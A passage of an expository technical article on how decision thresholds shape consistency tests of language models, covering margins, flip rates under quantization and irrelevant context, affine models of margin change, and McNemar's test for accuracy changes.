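# Decision thresholds in consistency tests of language models

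## Where thresholds enter a consistency test

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A consistency test asks the model the same question under two conditions that differ only in something that should not matter, and compares the answers. Such tests exist because people who use a model for customer service, medical questions or content moderation usually expect it to treat like cases alike. The published result is nearly always the share of answers that changed, of requests that the model refused, or of checks that it passed. But the numbers inside the model vary continuously, so each share depends on where a cut-off falls among them.

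### What should stay the same

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" only for repeated runs under identical conditions, and "robustness" when the wording or the environment changes. A wider sense of "consistency" that covers both is more useful for discussing thresholds, because the same cut-offs appear whatever the tester varies. Most of the tests fall under five kinds of variation.

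The most familiar consistency tests reword the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers across paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to every paraphrase for 70–85% of the questions, and two to four different answers for the rest. Other tests add irrelevant context. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) appended a random passage of encyclopedia text to yes/no questions about images. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers. When a short line introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", it changed 42.0%.

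Tests of user pressure record an answer, add a line in which the user objects, and ask again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, pair each exchange with an otherwise identical control without the objection.

Repeating a run with no changes can also produce a different answer, even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding, which makes the result of a long sum on a graphics processor depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends on what else the processor is doing.

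Finally, a tester can compare a model with a compressed copy, which uses less memory because it stores the weights less precisely or drops some of them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models and checked how often a copy's preferred token differed from the original's.

### From scores to a reply

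A toy example in Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, makes the first steps concrete. A customer-support system has read the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", and its whole vocabulary consists of four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The model gives each of them a raw score, or logit. The four logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

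pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

The margin is the log-probability of the preferred option minus that of its closest rival. At T = 1 it equals the difference between their logits, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Here it is 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The decision boundary is the point where the margin reaches zero and another option takes the lead. No threshold has been applied yet, so a small change in one logit shifts all four probabilities slightly.

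A continuous quantity first becomes a category when the decoder chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It picks "look up the order" at a margin of 1.15 and would also pick it at 0.01 or 10, so the size of the margin is lost. Sampled decoding assigns each of the four tokens an interval as long as its probability, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. It picks "look up the order" in 63.7% of draws. At a temperature of 0.5 this share rises to 86.9%, and at 2.0 it falls to 45.3%, although the logits are the same in all three cases. A single draw yields only one token, but over many draws the frequencies approach the probabilities, so a tester who samples often enough recovers most of the information that greedy decoding discards.

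The model then adds the chosen token to the context and computes scores for the next one, so an early difference between runs can affect every later token. In the systems that Hydari and Iqbal describe, software parses the finished reply into an action, so two runs on the same customer message may lead to an account lookup in one and an escalation to a human in the other.

### From a reply to a published rate

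A judge, which can be a model or a rule, has to turn each free-text reply into a label, and this is the second place where a category appears. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, used a judge model that sorts replies into direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers. They merged both kinds of refusal into one label and also counted nine empty replies as refusals. A second judge model agreed well with the first, giving the same refused-or-answered label for 95.3% of 85,927 replies, but about one label in twenty still depended on the choice of judge.

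A simple scoring rule can mark a reply correct even when it doesn't answer the question. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a model that was asked a yes-or-no question about whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's own scoring code picks the option closest in spelling to the reply, with no minimum similarity, so it chose "Yes" and marked the reply correct. A stricter rule marks the reply wrong because it names no option, and a human reader records that the model gave no answer. Over 1,670 such items, Pixtral-12B's accuracy was 65.6% under the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% under the stricter rule, on identical stored replies. The two rules agreed exactly for three other models, which answered with a clean option letter. The size of the problem therefore depends on how the model writes as well as on the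 rule.

Errors in parsing a model's answers can affect a study's conclusions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found that in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, the first version of the study's answer parser had returned the option the model had just rejected. Six of the study's twelve comparisons would have been statistically significant with that version, compared with four after the parser was corrected.

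The next step, turning labels into a rate, often involves a threshold too. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the yes/no answer. One measure in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the original answer with the majority answer across the paraphrases. If four out of five paraphrases agree with the original and one does not, the question counts as flipped only under the first rule. The effect of this choice varies. On 500 questions, *PSF-Med* compared its rule with the plain share of paraphrase pairs that disagree, and the two ranked the models identically.

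Majority votes can also hide small changes. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, running each prompt five times. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, the label changed in six trials, three in each direction, but no prompt's majority verdict changed. The change from 4.6 to 4.7 was large enough to appear in both measures, with 112 changed trials and 23 prompts newly refused by majority vote.

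### Three counts and two alternatives

Three kinds of rate come out of this process.

- The flip rate is the share of items whose discrete answer differs between two conditions or two versions of a model.
- The refusal rate is the share of requests whose replies the judge labels as refusals. According to *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), safety evaluations such as SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench and WildGuard report it as a primary metric.
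- The pass rate is the share of items or runs whose output meets a fixed criterion, such as a correct answer or a minimum score. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), for instance, accepts a reply when a judge's score reaches 0.7. Cut-offs of this kind are also at issue in the dispute over whether larger models gain abilities suddenly.

A flip rate compares two conditions item by item. Refusal and pass rates each describe one condition, so a consistency test has to subtract one condition's rate from another's or measure the spread across runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure the spread by running each task several times, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, the maximum. An agent that passes every task half of the time has the same 50% pass rate but scores 0.

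Two families of measures need no cut-off on the answer. The first tracks the margin between answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports how far rewording a question moves the margin between "yes" and "no", alongside the usual flip rate. This shows movement even when both answers match. The second family measures the distance between whole output distributions, for example by total variation or KL divergence. Setting a limit on the distance turns the measure back into a count, as in the consistency score in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), which treats two outputs as consistent when the distance between them is below a chosen value.

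### Two items, two kinds of error

For a model that answers only "yes" or "no", let m be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Keeping this order fixed makes it easier to follow an item across two conditions, since m is then negative whenever "no" is more likely. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Suppose the model is nearly undecided on one question and confident on another, and a tester rewords both and decodes greedily.

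| Item | Margin before | Margin after | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | What the count records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly undecided | +0.1 | −0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | a flip |
| Confident | +4 | +0.5 | 98.2% | 62.2% | no change |

The confident item's margin moved 17.5 times as far as the nearly undecided item's, and its probability fell by 36 percentage points, compared with 5. Yet the flip count includes only the nearly undecided item. This is a threshold artifact, meaning that the score reflects where the cut-off lies relative to the items rather than how far the model's behaviour moved. Such an artifact can exaggerate a small movement that happens to cross the cut-off, because it counts as a full flip, or conceal a large movement that stops short of the cut-off, because it isn't counted at all.

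If answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, the model would answer "no" to the confident item in 1.8% of draws before the rewording and 37.8% after it. A few dozen draws would be enough to show this change. For the nearly undecided item, a standard significance test would need roughly 1,600 draws in each condition to be likely to detect the difference.

Both errors occur in practice. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in images and found that irrelevant text changed a margin of m to about 0.55m − 1.05. On that fitted line, a confident margin of +4 drops to about +1.15. Only 2.3% of the answers flipped, so a reader who saw only the flip rate would conclude that the text had hardly any effect. In Felicio's measurements, the flip rate exaggerated the effect of the mildest perturbations. The usual 16-bit number format rounds logits so coarsely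 that the two leading tokens tied exactly at 1.16% of the steps in a typical setting, and these ties accounted for most of the flips under those perturbations.

A flip can reflect a large change in the margin. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of a chest X-ray for which the model's margin for "yes" was 8.75 for the question "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?" Counting flips correctly includes this case. But if the second margin had been +0.625, the test would have recorded the answers as consistent, even though the margin would still have fallen by more than 8 nats.

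Counts and continuous measures can disagree about the direction of an effect. Rastogi inserted the same irrelevant sentence into the profile of either a candidate the model had earlier named as rejected or one it had not mentioned. In the version with six candidates, the model switched to the edited profile only when the sentence was added to the rejected candidate's in 36 cases, and only when it was added to the unmentioned candidate's in 9. The average change in probability, however, favoured the unmentioned candidate. A threshold artifact is a plausible explanation, since the rejected candidate started with more than twice the probability of the other and may have needed a smaller increase to be chosen. A check on items where the two started closer together included too few items to show whether this was the cause.

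The flip on the nearly undecided item can still matter. If "yes" means that a customer gets a refund, a margin of −0.1 means no refund, even though the model gives "yes" a probability of 47.5%. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. Some software also depends on exact agreement. Felicio mentions systems that reuse stored outputs, tests that compare one model version with the next, and speculative decoding, in which a smaller draft model proposes tokens for a larger one to check. Under greedy decoding, the larger model accepts a proposed token only if it is also its own first choice, so it rejects a close second choice just as it rejects a very unlikely token. For uses like these, the number of flips is the right measure. The artifact appears when someone treats that number as a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

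## How a change in margin becomes a changed answer

An answer flips when its margin crosses zero, which depends on how far from zero the margin started and on how far and in which direction it moved. Two simple models of this movement can be used to relate margins to the flip rate. One assumes that margins scatter at random around their old values, and the other that they all follow the same rule, such as a step towards "no". The two models produce different patterns of flips, though often similar flip rates.

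### Random movement

Let m be an item's margin before the change, with a sign that shows which of two answers leads. Afterwards the margin is

m′ = m + e

where e is a random amount, independent of m, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. This is a natural first guess for quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Every weight picks up a small rounding error, many of these errors feed into the margin, and a sum of many small errors tends towards a normal distribution.

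If m is positive, the answer flips when e falls below −m. Dividing by s turns e into a standard normal variable, so the probability of this is Φ(−m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. A negative m gives the same result by symmetry:

P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m| / s)

The probability that an answer flips depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the noise s. An item exactly on the boundary flips half the time. The probability falls to 25% at |m| = 0.67s, 5% at |m| = 1.65s, and about 3 in 100,000 at |m| = 4s. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies the same calculation to refusals.

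"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because a quantized model's weights are fixed. Apart from rounding effects in repeated runs, a given item either flips every time or never does. The formula gives the expected share of flips among many items with the same margin.

According to *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Rodolà, 2026), the leading option is certain to stay ahead after rounding only if its lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error in any score. Its score could fall by the largest error while the runner-up's rises by the same amount.

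### The share of items near the boundary

The overall flip rate is the average of Φ(−|m|/s) over all items, so it depends on both the noise and the margins. Suppose s = 0.5 and every item has a margin of either 0.25 or 2. Items with a margin of 0.25 are half of s from the boundary and flip 31% of the time. Items with a margin of 2 are four times s from the boundary and almost never flip. A model with 40% of its items at 0.25 then has a flip rate of about 12%, while a model with 5% of its items there has a flip rate of about 1.5%.

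| Share of items at margin 0.25 (the rest at 2) | Flip rate, s = 0.5 | Flip rate, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 4.2% |

The two models' margins moved equally far on average, but one model's flip rate is eight times the other's. Doubling s multiplies the first model's flip rate by 1.4 and the second's by 2.7, so flip rates are not proportional to the noise either.

Real margins are spread out continuously. If they are spread roughly evenly within a few noise units of zero, the average simplifies to

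flip rate ≈ 0.8 × s × f(0)

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of items per unit of margin there, and 0.8 is a rounded value of √(2/π). If 10% of items have margins between −0.5 and +0.5, for example, f(0) is 0.1, and noise of s = 0.5 should flip about 4% of answers. Felicio's finding that flip rates closely track total variation fits this picture, since a given movement in the logits shifts more probability when two options are nearly tied.

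In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) report a comparison close to the worked example. They compressed Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. The margin was below 1 for 4% of questions similar to its training data and 59% of questions from public benchmarks. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits in small groups, the same compressed model gave a different decision from the original on 4.3% of the familiar questions and 21.4% of the public ones. Khan and Tiwari attribute much of this gap to the margins.

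Training can also determine how many items lie near the boundary. Rodolà found that quantized models that kept their classification accuracy still changed 14–46% of their top search results. A classifier's training pushes the correct class's score away from the others, but nothing in a search model's training separates the best document from the second best. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) also predicts flips in search from the margins and the spread of the errors.

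Flips are concentrated among answers with small margins, as expected from the formula. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), reducing weights to 6 bits changed 3.4% of an image classifier's answers overall and 16.9% in the fifth of images with the smallest margins. A fifth of 16.9% is 3.4%, so that group contained practically all the flips. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized language models for social bias and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Near-ties can flip even without any meaningful change to the model. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), merging a fine-tuned add-on into the main weights of small decision models changed 0.45–0.68% of top choices.

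### A test on quantized reward models

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) provides the most detailed test of the noise model, using reward models, which give a reply a single score. Developers use these scores to train other models and to pick the best of several candidate replies. Because a reward model may have to score many candidates, operators often quantize it to 4 bits, usually after checking that its benchmark accuracy barely changes.

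The test covered eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four methods of 4-bit quantization, and 2,985 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark, which labels one reply in each pair as better. The margin is the score the model gives the better reply minus the score it gives the worse one, so a positive margin means a correct decision. Quantization flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions, depending on the model and method. For a model built on Llama-3.2-1B, the NF4 method flipped 119 decisions, or 3.99%. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

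Larger models flipped less. Among the reward models based on Qwen3, the flip rate under NF4 fell from 6.83% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.21% at 8 billion, while the noise fell by much less, from about 1.58 score units to 1.00. Most of the improvement came from wider margins: the share of comparisons with margins within two noise units of zero dropped from 24.9% to 7.0%. Noise in raw score units is therefore a poor guide to flip rates across model families. Under NF4, Llama-3.2-1B had less noise than Qwen3-1.7B (0.87 against 1.29) but more flips (3.99% against 3.58%), because the Llama models' scores lie closer together.

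Shewale and colleagues took s to be the standard deviation of the change in margin. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, 89–100% of the flips had an original margin within 2s of zero. This roughly matches the formula, which puts 98% of flips in that range if margins are evenly spread. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, even when s was estimated on one half of the pairs and applied to the other. For Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, it predicted 7.3%, against 3.8% observed. Shewale and colleagues do not explain the excess. Possibly, a few pairs with very large changes inflate s, while most pairs, including those near the boundary, move less than s implies.

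The margin still predicted very well which decisions would flip. A flipped pair had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one in 92.7% of possible comparisons between the two groups. Any formula that decreases steadily as |m| grows ranks the pairs the same way, so the normal distribution does not improve the ranking. Counting flips on a sample was a better way to estimate how many decisions would flip than using the noise model. With 200 problems, the sample estimate missed the true rate on similar data by 0.99 percentage points on average, compared with 2.35 for the noise model.

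The noise model did better than a carried-over flip rate when the new items had different margins. Shewale and colleagues applied it to 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. With s taken from RewardBench, its average error was 0.59 points. Carrying over the RewardBench flip rate gave an error of 3.40 points, because a flip rate depends on the margins of the items it was measured on. A logistic curve fitted to the margins transferred about as well as the noise model, so the advantage comes from using the margins rather than from the noise model itself.

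The formula predicted too few flips in two of six combinations of method and generative judge, a language model that compares two replies and writes "A" or "B". The margin here is the difference between the logits of the two verdicts, averaged over both orders of presentation. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B under INT4-RTN, a simple round-to-nearest method, where 37.6% of decisions flipped and the formula predicted 23.6%. Some judges' decisions flipped even with margins three to five noise units from zero, where normally distributed noise causes almost no flips. A shift common to all comparisons could have this effect, because a standard deviation measures only the spread around the average change, not the average itself.

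Flips in pairs of replies can add up when a reward model chooses among many replies. Shewale and colleagues used the original and the NF4 version of the Llama-3.2-1B model to pick the best of the same 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two versions picked different candidates for 50.3% of the problems. With 64 candidates, the top scores are usually close, and 16-bit rounding makes some scores tie exactly. Setting ties aside, the choice changed for 34.5% of problems. The final answer changed for only 4.5%, since different solutions often reach the same result. Across six combinations of model and method, 14.6–65.7% of the choices changed (again without ties), as did 2.6–9.6% of the answers.

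Zero-mean noise pushes a margin up as often as down, but some of the flips went mostly one way. On the problems with persuasive wrong solutions, INT4-RTN turned 146 correct decisions into wrong ones and 54 wrong ones into correct ones across four models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Part of this imbalance arose because between 68% and 84% of the comparisons near the boundary started out correct, so more decisions could go wrong. But NF4 had the opposite effect on two models from another family, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. Symmetric noise does not easily explain both results, which suggests that some of the movement was systematic.

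### Movement by a common rule

A simple model of systematic movement is a straight line, also called an affine transformation:

m′ = am + b

The slope a stretches or shrinks all the margins, and the intercept b shifts them all in one direction. An original margin m becomes am + b, which is zero when m = −b/a, so the boundary on the original scale moves from 0 to −b/a. If a is positive, only items with original margins between those two values flip.

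Shrinkage alone, with b = 0 and a between 0 and 1, flips no answers because it reduces the size of each margin without changing its sign. It can still have a large effect on the flip rate when combined with a shift or noise, because it moves every margin closer to zero, where a smaller change is enough to reverse the sign.

Wang and colleagues found that lines of this kind describe the effect of irrelevant text on models that answer yes/no questions about images. With margins again measured as "yes" minus "no", the fitted line for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the benchmark POPE puts the new boundary at 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9. A "yes" with a probability of up to 87% should therefore become a "no". The lines for three other benchmarks are much the same:

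| Benchmark | a | b | New boundary (−b/a) | R² | Flip rate | Change in share of "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.55 | −1.05 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 2.3% | −1.8 |
| MME | 0.54 | −1.08 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 9.0% | −7.9 |
| AMBER | 0.52 | −1.15 | 2.2 | 0.79 | 6.3% | −1.3 |
| GQA | 0.48 | −0.92 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 7.6% | +2.3 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new margins that the line accounts for. POPE and MME have almost identical lines, but the flip rate is about four times as high on MME, probably because more MME items started just on the "yes" side of the boundary.

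The last two columns also allow a check on the model. A line with a negative intercept should produce flips only from "yes" to "no". The flip rate is the sum of the flips in both directions, and the change in the share of "yes" is the difference between them, so we can work out how many went each way. On POPE and MME, about nine in ten went from "yes" to "no", as the line predicts. On AMBER only six in ten did, and on GQA most flips went from "no" to "yes". Either scatter around the line, which is larger for these last two benchmarks, strongly affects their flips, or the line fits badly near zero.

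Why should the rule be a straight line? Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its context. The weights have to add up to one, so new text takes some of the weight away from the image and the question. If the original tokens keep a share λ, the result is roughly a weighted average:

m′ ≈ λm + (1 − λ)m_text

where m_text is the margin that the text would produce by itself. The slope is then λ and the intercept is (1 − λ)m_text. With the POPE values, the original tokens keep 55% of the weight and the text's own margin is −1.05 / 0.45, or about −2.3, a clear "no". When a line introduced the text as a possible caption for the image, the slope fell but the intercept stayed about the same. This fits the explanation only partly. If the text had simply gained weight, the intercept should have become more negative as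 well, unless the introduction also weakened the text's own pull towards "no".

The pattern extends beyond yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues report R² values of 0.73–0.94 for multiple-choice questions and 0.58–0.92 for more realistic question answering with irrelevant context. At 0.58, a linear fit leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

### Whether compression shrinks margins

Quantization scatters a model's margins and may also shrink them. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) argue for shrinkage in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Khan and Tiwari, Wu et al. fit a line to the margins before and after quantization, with a slope usually below one, and use it to predict the flip rates of 16 language models.

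Khan and Tiwari tried the same fit on Laya and found no such shrinkage from rounding. As precision dropped from 8 bits to 3, the slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, but the intercept fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the standard deviation of the scatter around the line rose from 0.14 to 2.47. At 4 bits, the scatter (1.30) was three times as large as the shift (−0.43). The line and its scatter predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width, so the account fits this model well.

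The intercept in this fit has a different meaning from the one for irrelevant text, because Khan and Tiwari measure each margin from the option that the uncompressed model preferred. A negative intercept means that the original preferences weakened, and does not imply a bias towards any particular answer. Suppose two yes/no items have "yes" minus "no" margins of +4 and −4 nats, and the preference for the original answer falls by 1.2 nats in each. Measured from the preferred option, both margins go from 4 to 2.8, which looks like a shift of −1.2. Measured as "yes" minus "no", they go from +4 to +2.8 and from −4 to −2.8, which looks like shrinkage to 70% with no shift. Results on shrinkage are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same sign convention for the margin.

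Other kinds of compression clearly do shrink margins. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top 8 of Laya's 28 layers, the slope fell to 0.11. On the fitted line, an item with a margin of 5 ended up at about 0.4. Yet only 2.4% of decisions flipped, compared with the 11.6% predicted from the line and its scatter. Judged by flips alone, this model would seem safer than the one rounded to 4 bits, which kept its slope but flipped 5.4% of the same items. The damage shows up in the probabilities, which became far too close to even. Dividing all the logits by a fitted temperature of 0.09 spread the probabilities out again and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 55.5 to 2.5 percentage points, without changing any decision.

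Margins can shrink without the shrinkage being much help in predicting flips. Shewale and colleagues found that INT4-RTN reduced the margins of their smallest reward model by about two-fifths, with almost no shift. For each combination of model and method, they fitted a line with scatter to half of the comparisons and used it to predict the flips in the other half. The fitted line beat the plain noise model in only 17 of 30 combinations, hardly better than chance, and did worse in five of the eight combinations that used INT4-RTN.

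### Telling noise, shift and shrinkage apart

All three kinds of movement can occur together, in which case m′ = am + b + e. The probability that an item's new margin is negative is then Φ(−(am + b)/s). The table gives this probability for four items with s = 0.5, under noise alone, noise and a shift of −0.5, and noise and halved margins.

| Margin before | Flips: noise alone | Flips: noise and shift | Flips: noise and shrinkage |
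|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| +0.25 | 31% | 69% | 40% |
| −0.25 | 31% | 7% | 40% |
| −2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

The direction of the flips is more informative about the cause than their overall rate or their concentration at small margins. If half the items are at +0.25 and half at −0.25, the overall flip rates are 31%, 38% and 40%, which aren't enough to identify the cause. Flips are concentrated at small margins in all three columns, as they were for both quantization and irrelevant text. But with a shift, items on one side of the boundary flip ten times as often as equally close items on the other, while noise and shrinkage affect both sides equally.

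A tester needs the margins themselves to separate noise from shrinkage. Testers usually plot each item's new margin against its old one, with the same answer always counted as positive, and fit a line. The slope measures shrinkage, the intercept measures the shift, and the scatter around the line measures the noise. Khan and Tiwari tested whether the line describes the change well enough by fitting it on half of the items and predicting flips in the other half. Their layer deletions failed this check, even though an R² of 0.55 or 0.83 might have looked acceptable.

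Errors in the original margins can produce false shrinkage. If a tester estimates each margin from a limited number of sampled answers, some items will look more decided than they are, and their margins will tend to fall back towards the average on a second measurement. If the variance of these errors is a quarter of the variance of the true margins, the fitted slope will be 0.8 even when nothing has changed. The tester can measure the original condition twice and fit a line between the two sets of results, which shows how much of the apparent shrinkage comes from these errors. Reading margins directly from the logits largely avoids the problem.

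A threshold can also fail because the change in margin depends on the item, and even confident answers can flip. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) compares a model's probability for the correct answer before and after it used Python or Wikipedia. When Qwen3-Coder-30B started with a probability of at least 80%, it ended below 50% in 16.3% of cases. In one of these, a counting problem, the model first gave 99% to the correct option. Python returned the correct number, but the model then gave 99% to a wrong option that listed only that number.

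To test whether such flips were large random changes, Zhao and colleagues kept each item's starting log-odds and reassigned the observed changes at random among the items, which breaks any link between the two. Only 5.5% of the confident cases then fell below 50%, or 10.3% when the reassignment stayed within the same dataset and level of difficulty. The large downward changes had therefore fallen on confident items more often than would be expected if the changes were independent of the starting log-odds.

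Their explanation has the same form as the attention account. The new log-odds are a weighted average of the model's own log-odds and those the tool's evidence supports. But the evidence differs from one question to the next, so the shift does too, and no single boundary −b/a applies to all items. If the evidence points strongly enough to a wrong answer and carries enough weight, a margin of any size can cross zero. An audit that checks only items near the boundary would catch nearly all the flips that rounding caused in the reward models, but it would miss tool-induced flips in items with large margins.

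## Why accuracy hides changed answers, and how many change by chance

Developers who compress a model, or change the software that runs it, usually check that its benchmark accuracy has stayed the same. This check can miss most of the changed answers, because an answer that goes from wrong to right offsets one that goes from right to wrong. Counting these changes, called flips, avoids the problem, but the count can include changes that happen by chance, because some answers change even when a tester runs the same model twice.

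### Net change and flips

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after some change, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 38 | 262 | 300 |
| Total after | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 70.0% to 69.8%. But 40 answers go from right to wrong and 38 go from wrong to right, a total of 78, or 7.8% of all answers. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if those numbers were 4 and 2. In one of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues quantized, the changes in the two directions cancelled almost as completely.

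Even 7.8% may be too low. The model may have switched from one wrong option to another on some of the 262 questions it got wrong both times, and comparing correctness misses these flips. With 30 such flips, the full flip rate would be 10.8%. Someone who only wants correct answers can ignore them, but they matter when some wrong answers do more harm than others.

Two models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) added false health claims, labelled as unsupported, to 300 questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1 nano. Zhao and Yang attribute the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong answers. But more flips from wrong to right would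 have the same effect, and the difference is only six questions.

### Testing whether accuracy fell

McNemar's test (1947) is the usual way to check whether a difference like 40 against 38 could be due to chance. It ignores questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the change did not affect the model's underlying accuracy, each of the b + c changed answers was equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

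A fair coin tossed 78 times gives 40 or more heads about 45% of the time, so the example is no evidence of a decline. If the 78 changed answers had split 50 to 28, accuracy would have fallen by 2.2 points, and a fair coin gives at least 50 heads less than 1% of the time. The original version of the test compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the exact coin-toss version for checking compressed models, and tests only for a decline.

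Comparing answers to the same questions also makes the test more sensitive. With no true difference, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(f/N), where f is the share of answers that change correctness and N is the number of questions. This is 0.9 points in the example. A tester who treated the two accuracies as coming from independent sets of questions would calculate 2.0 points and miss smaller declines. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends computing differences question by question.

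Kübler and colleagues applied the test to several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark items. Two 8-bit versions had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%. Accuracy rose by 0.04 points in the first and fell by 0.79 points in the second, a drop that would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. We therefore can't tell from a model's flip rate whether it got worse.

### Flips in compressed models

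In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as a measure for compressed models. They compared five chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters to copies quantized by six methods, on seven benchmarks. Their count left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

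Most copies had accuracy within one point of the original's, but all methods except one changed many answers, up to 13.6%. One 8-bit copy of Yi-6B had the same MMLU accuracy as the original to two decimal places, although 3.6% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly balance, even though on MMLU a right answer can change to any of three wrong options and a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama-2-70B, this gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Their published rates imply that out of every 1,000 questions, about 32 went from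 right to wrong, 24 from wrong to right and 24 from one wrong option to another. Half of the wrong answers that changed became right, compared with the third expected from random choice, probably because the right option was often a close second.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips can reveal damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. They had GPT-4 score the models' replies to 80 two-part prompts, and Llama-2-70B's average fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23 in its quantized copies. For Llama-2-13B, however, the two copies with the most flips scored higher than the original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the scoring, but that noise also makes the link between flips and quality uncertain.

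They also did not measure how many answers flip without compression. When Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B a second time with the same command, 1.3% of its answers changed correctness. Changing only the hardware or the serving software raised this to 2.4–2.8%.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant text

Cancellation also occurs when a tester changes the prompt. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and two open-ended ones (Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA). They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten different texts.

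Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

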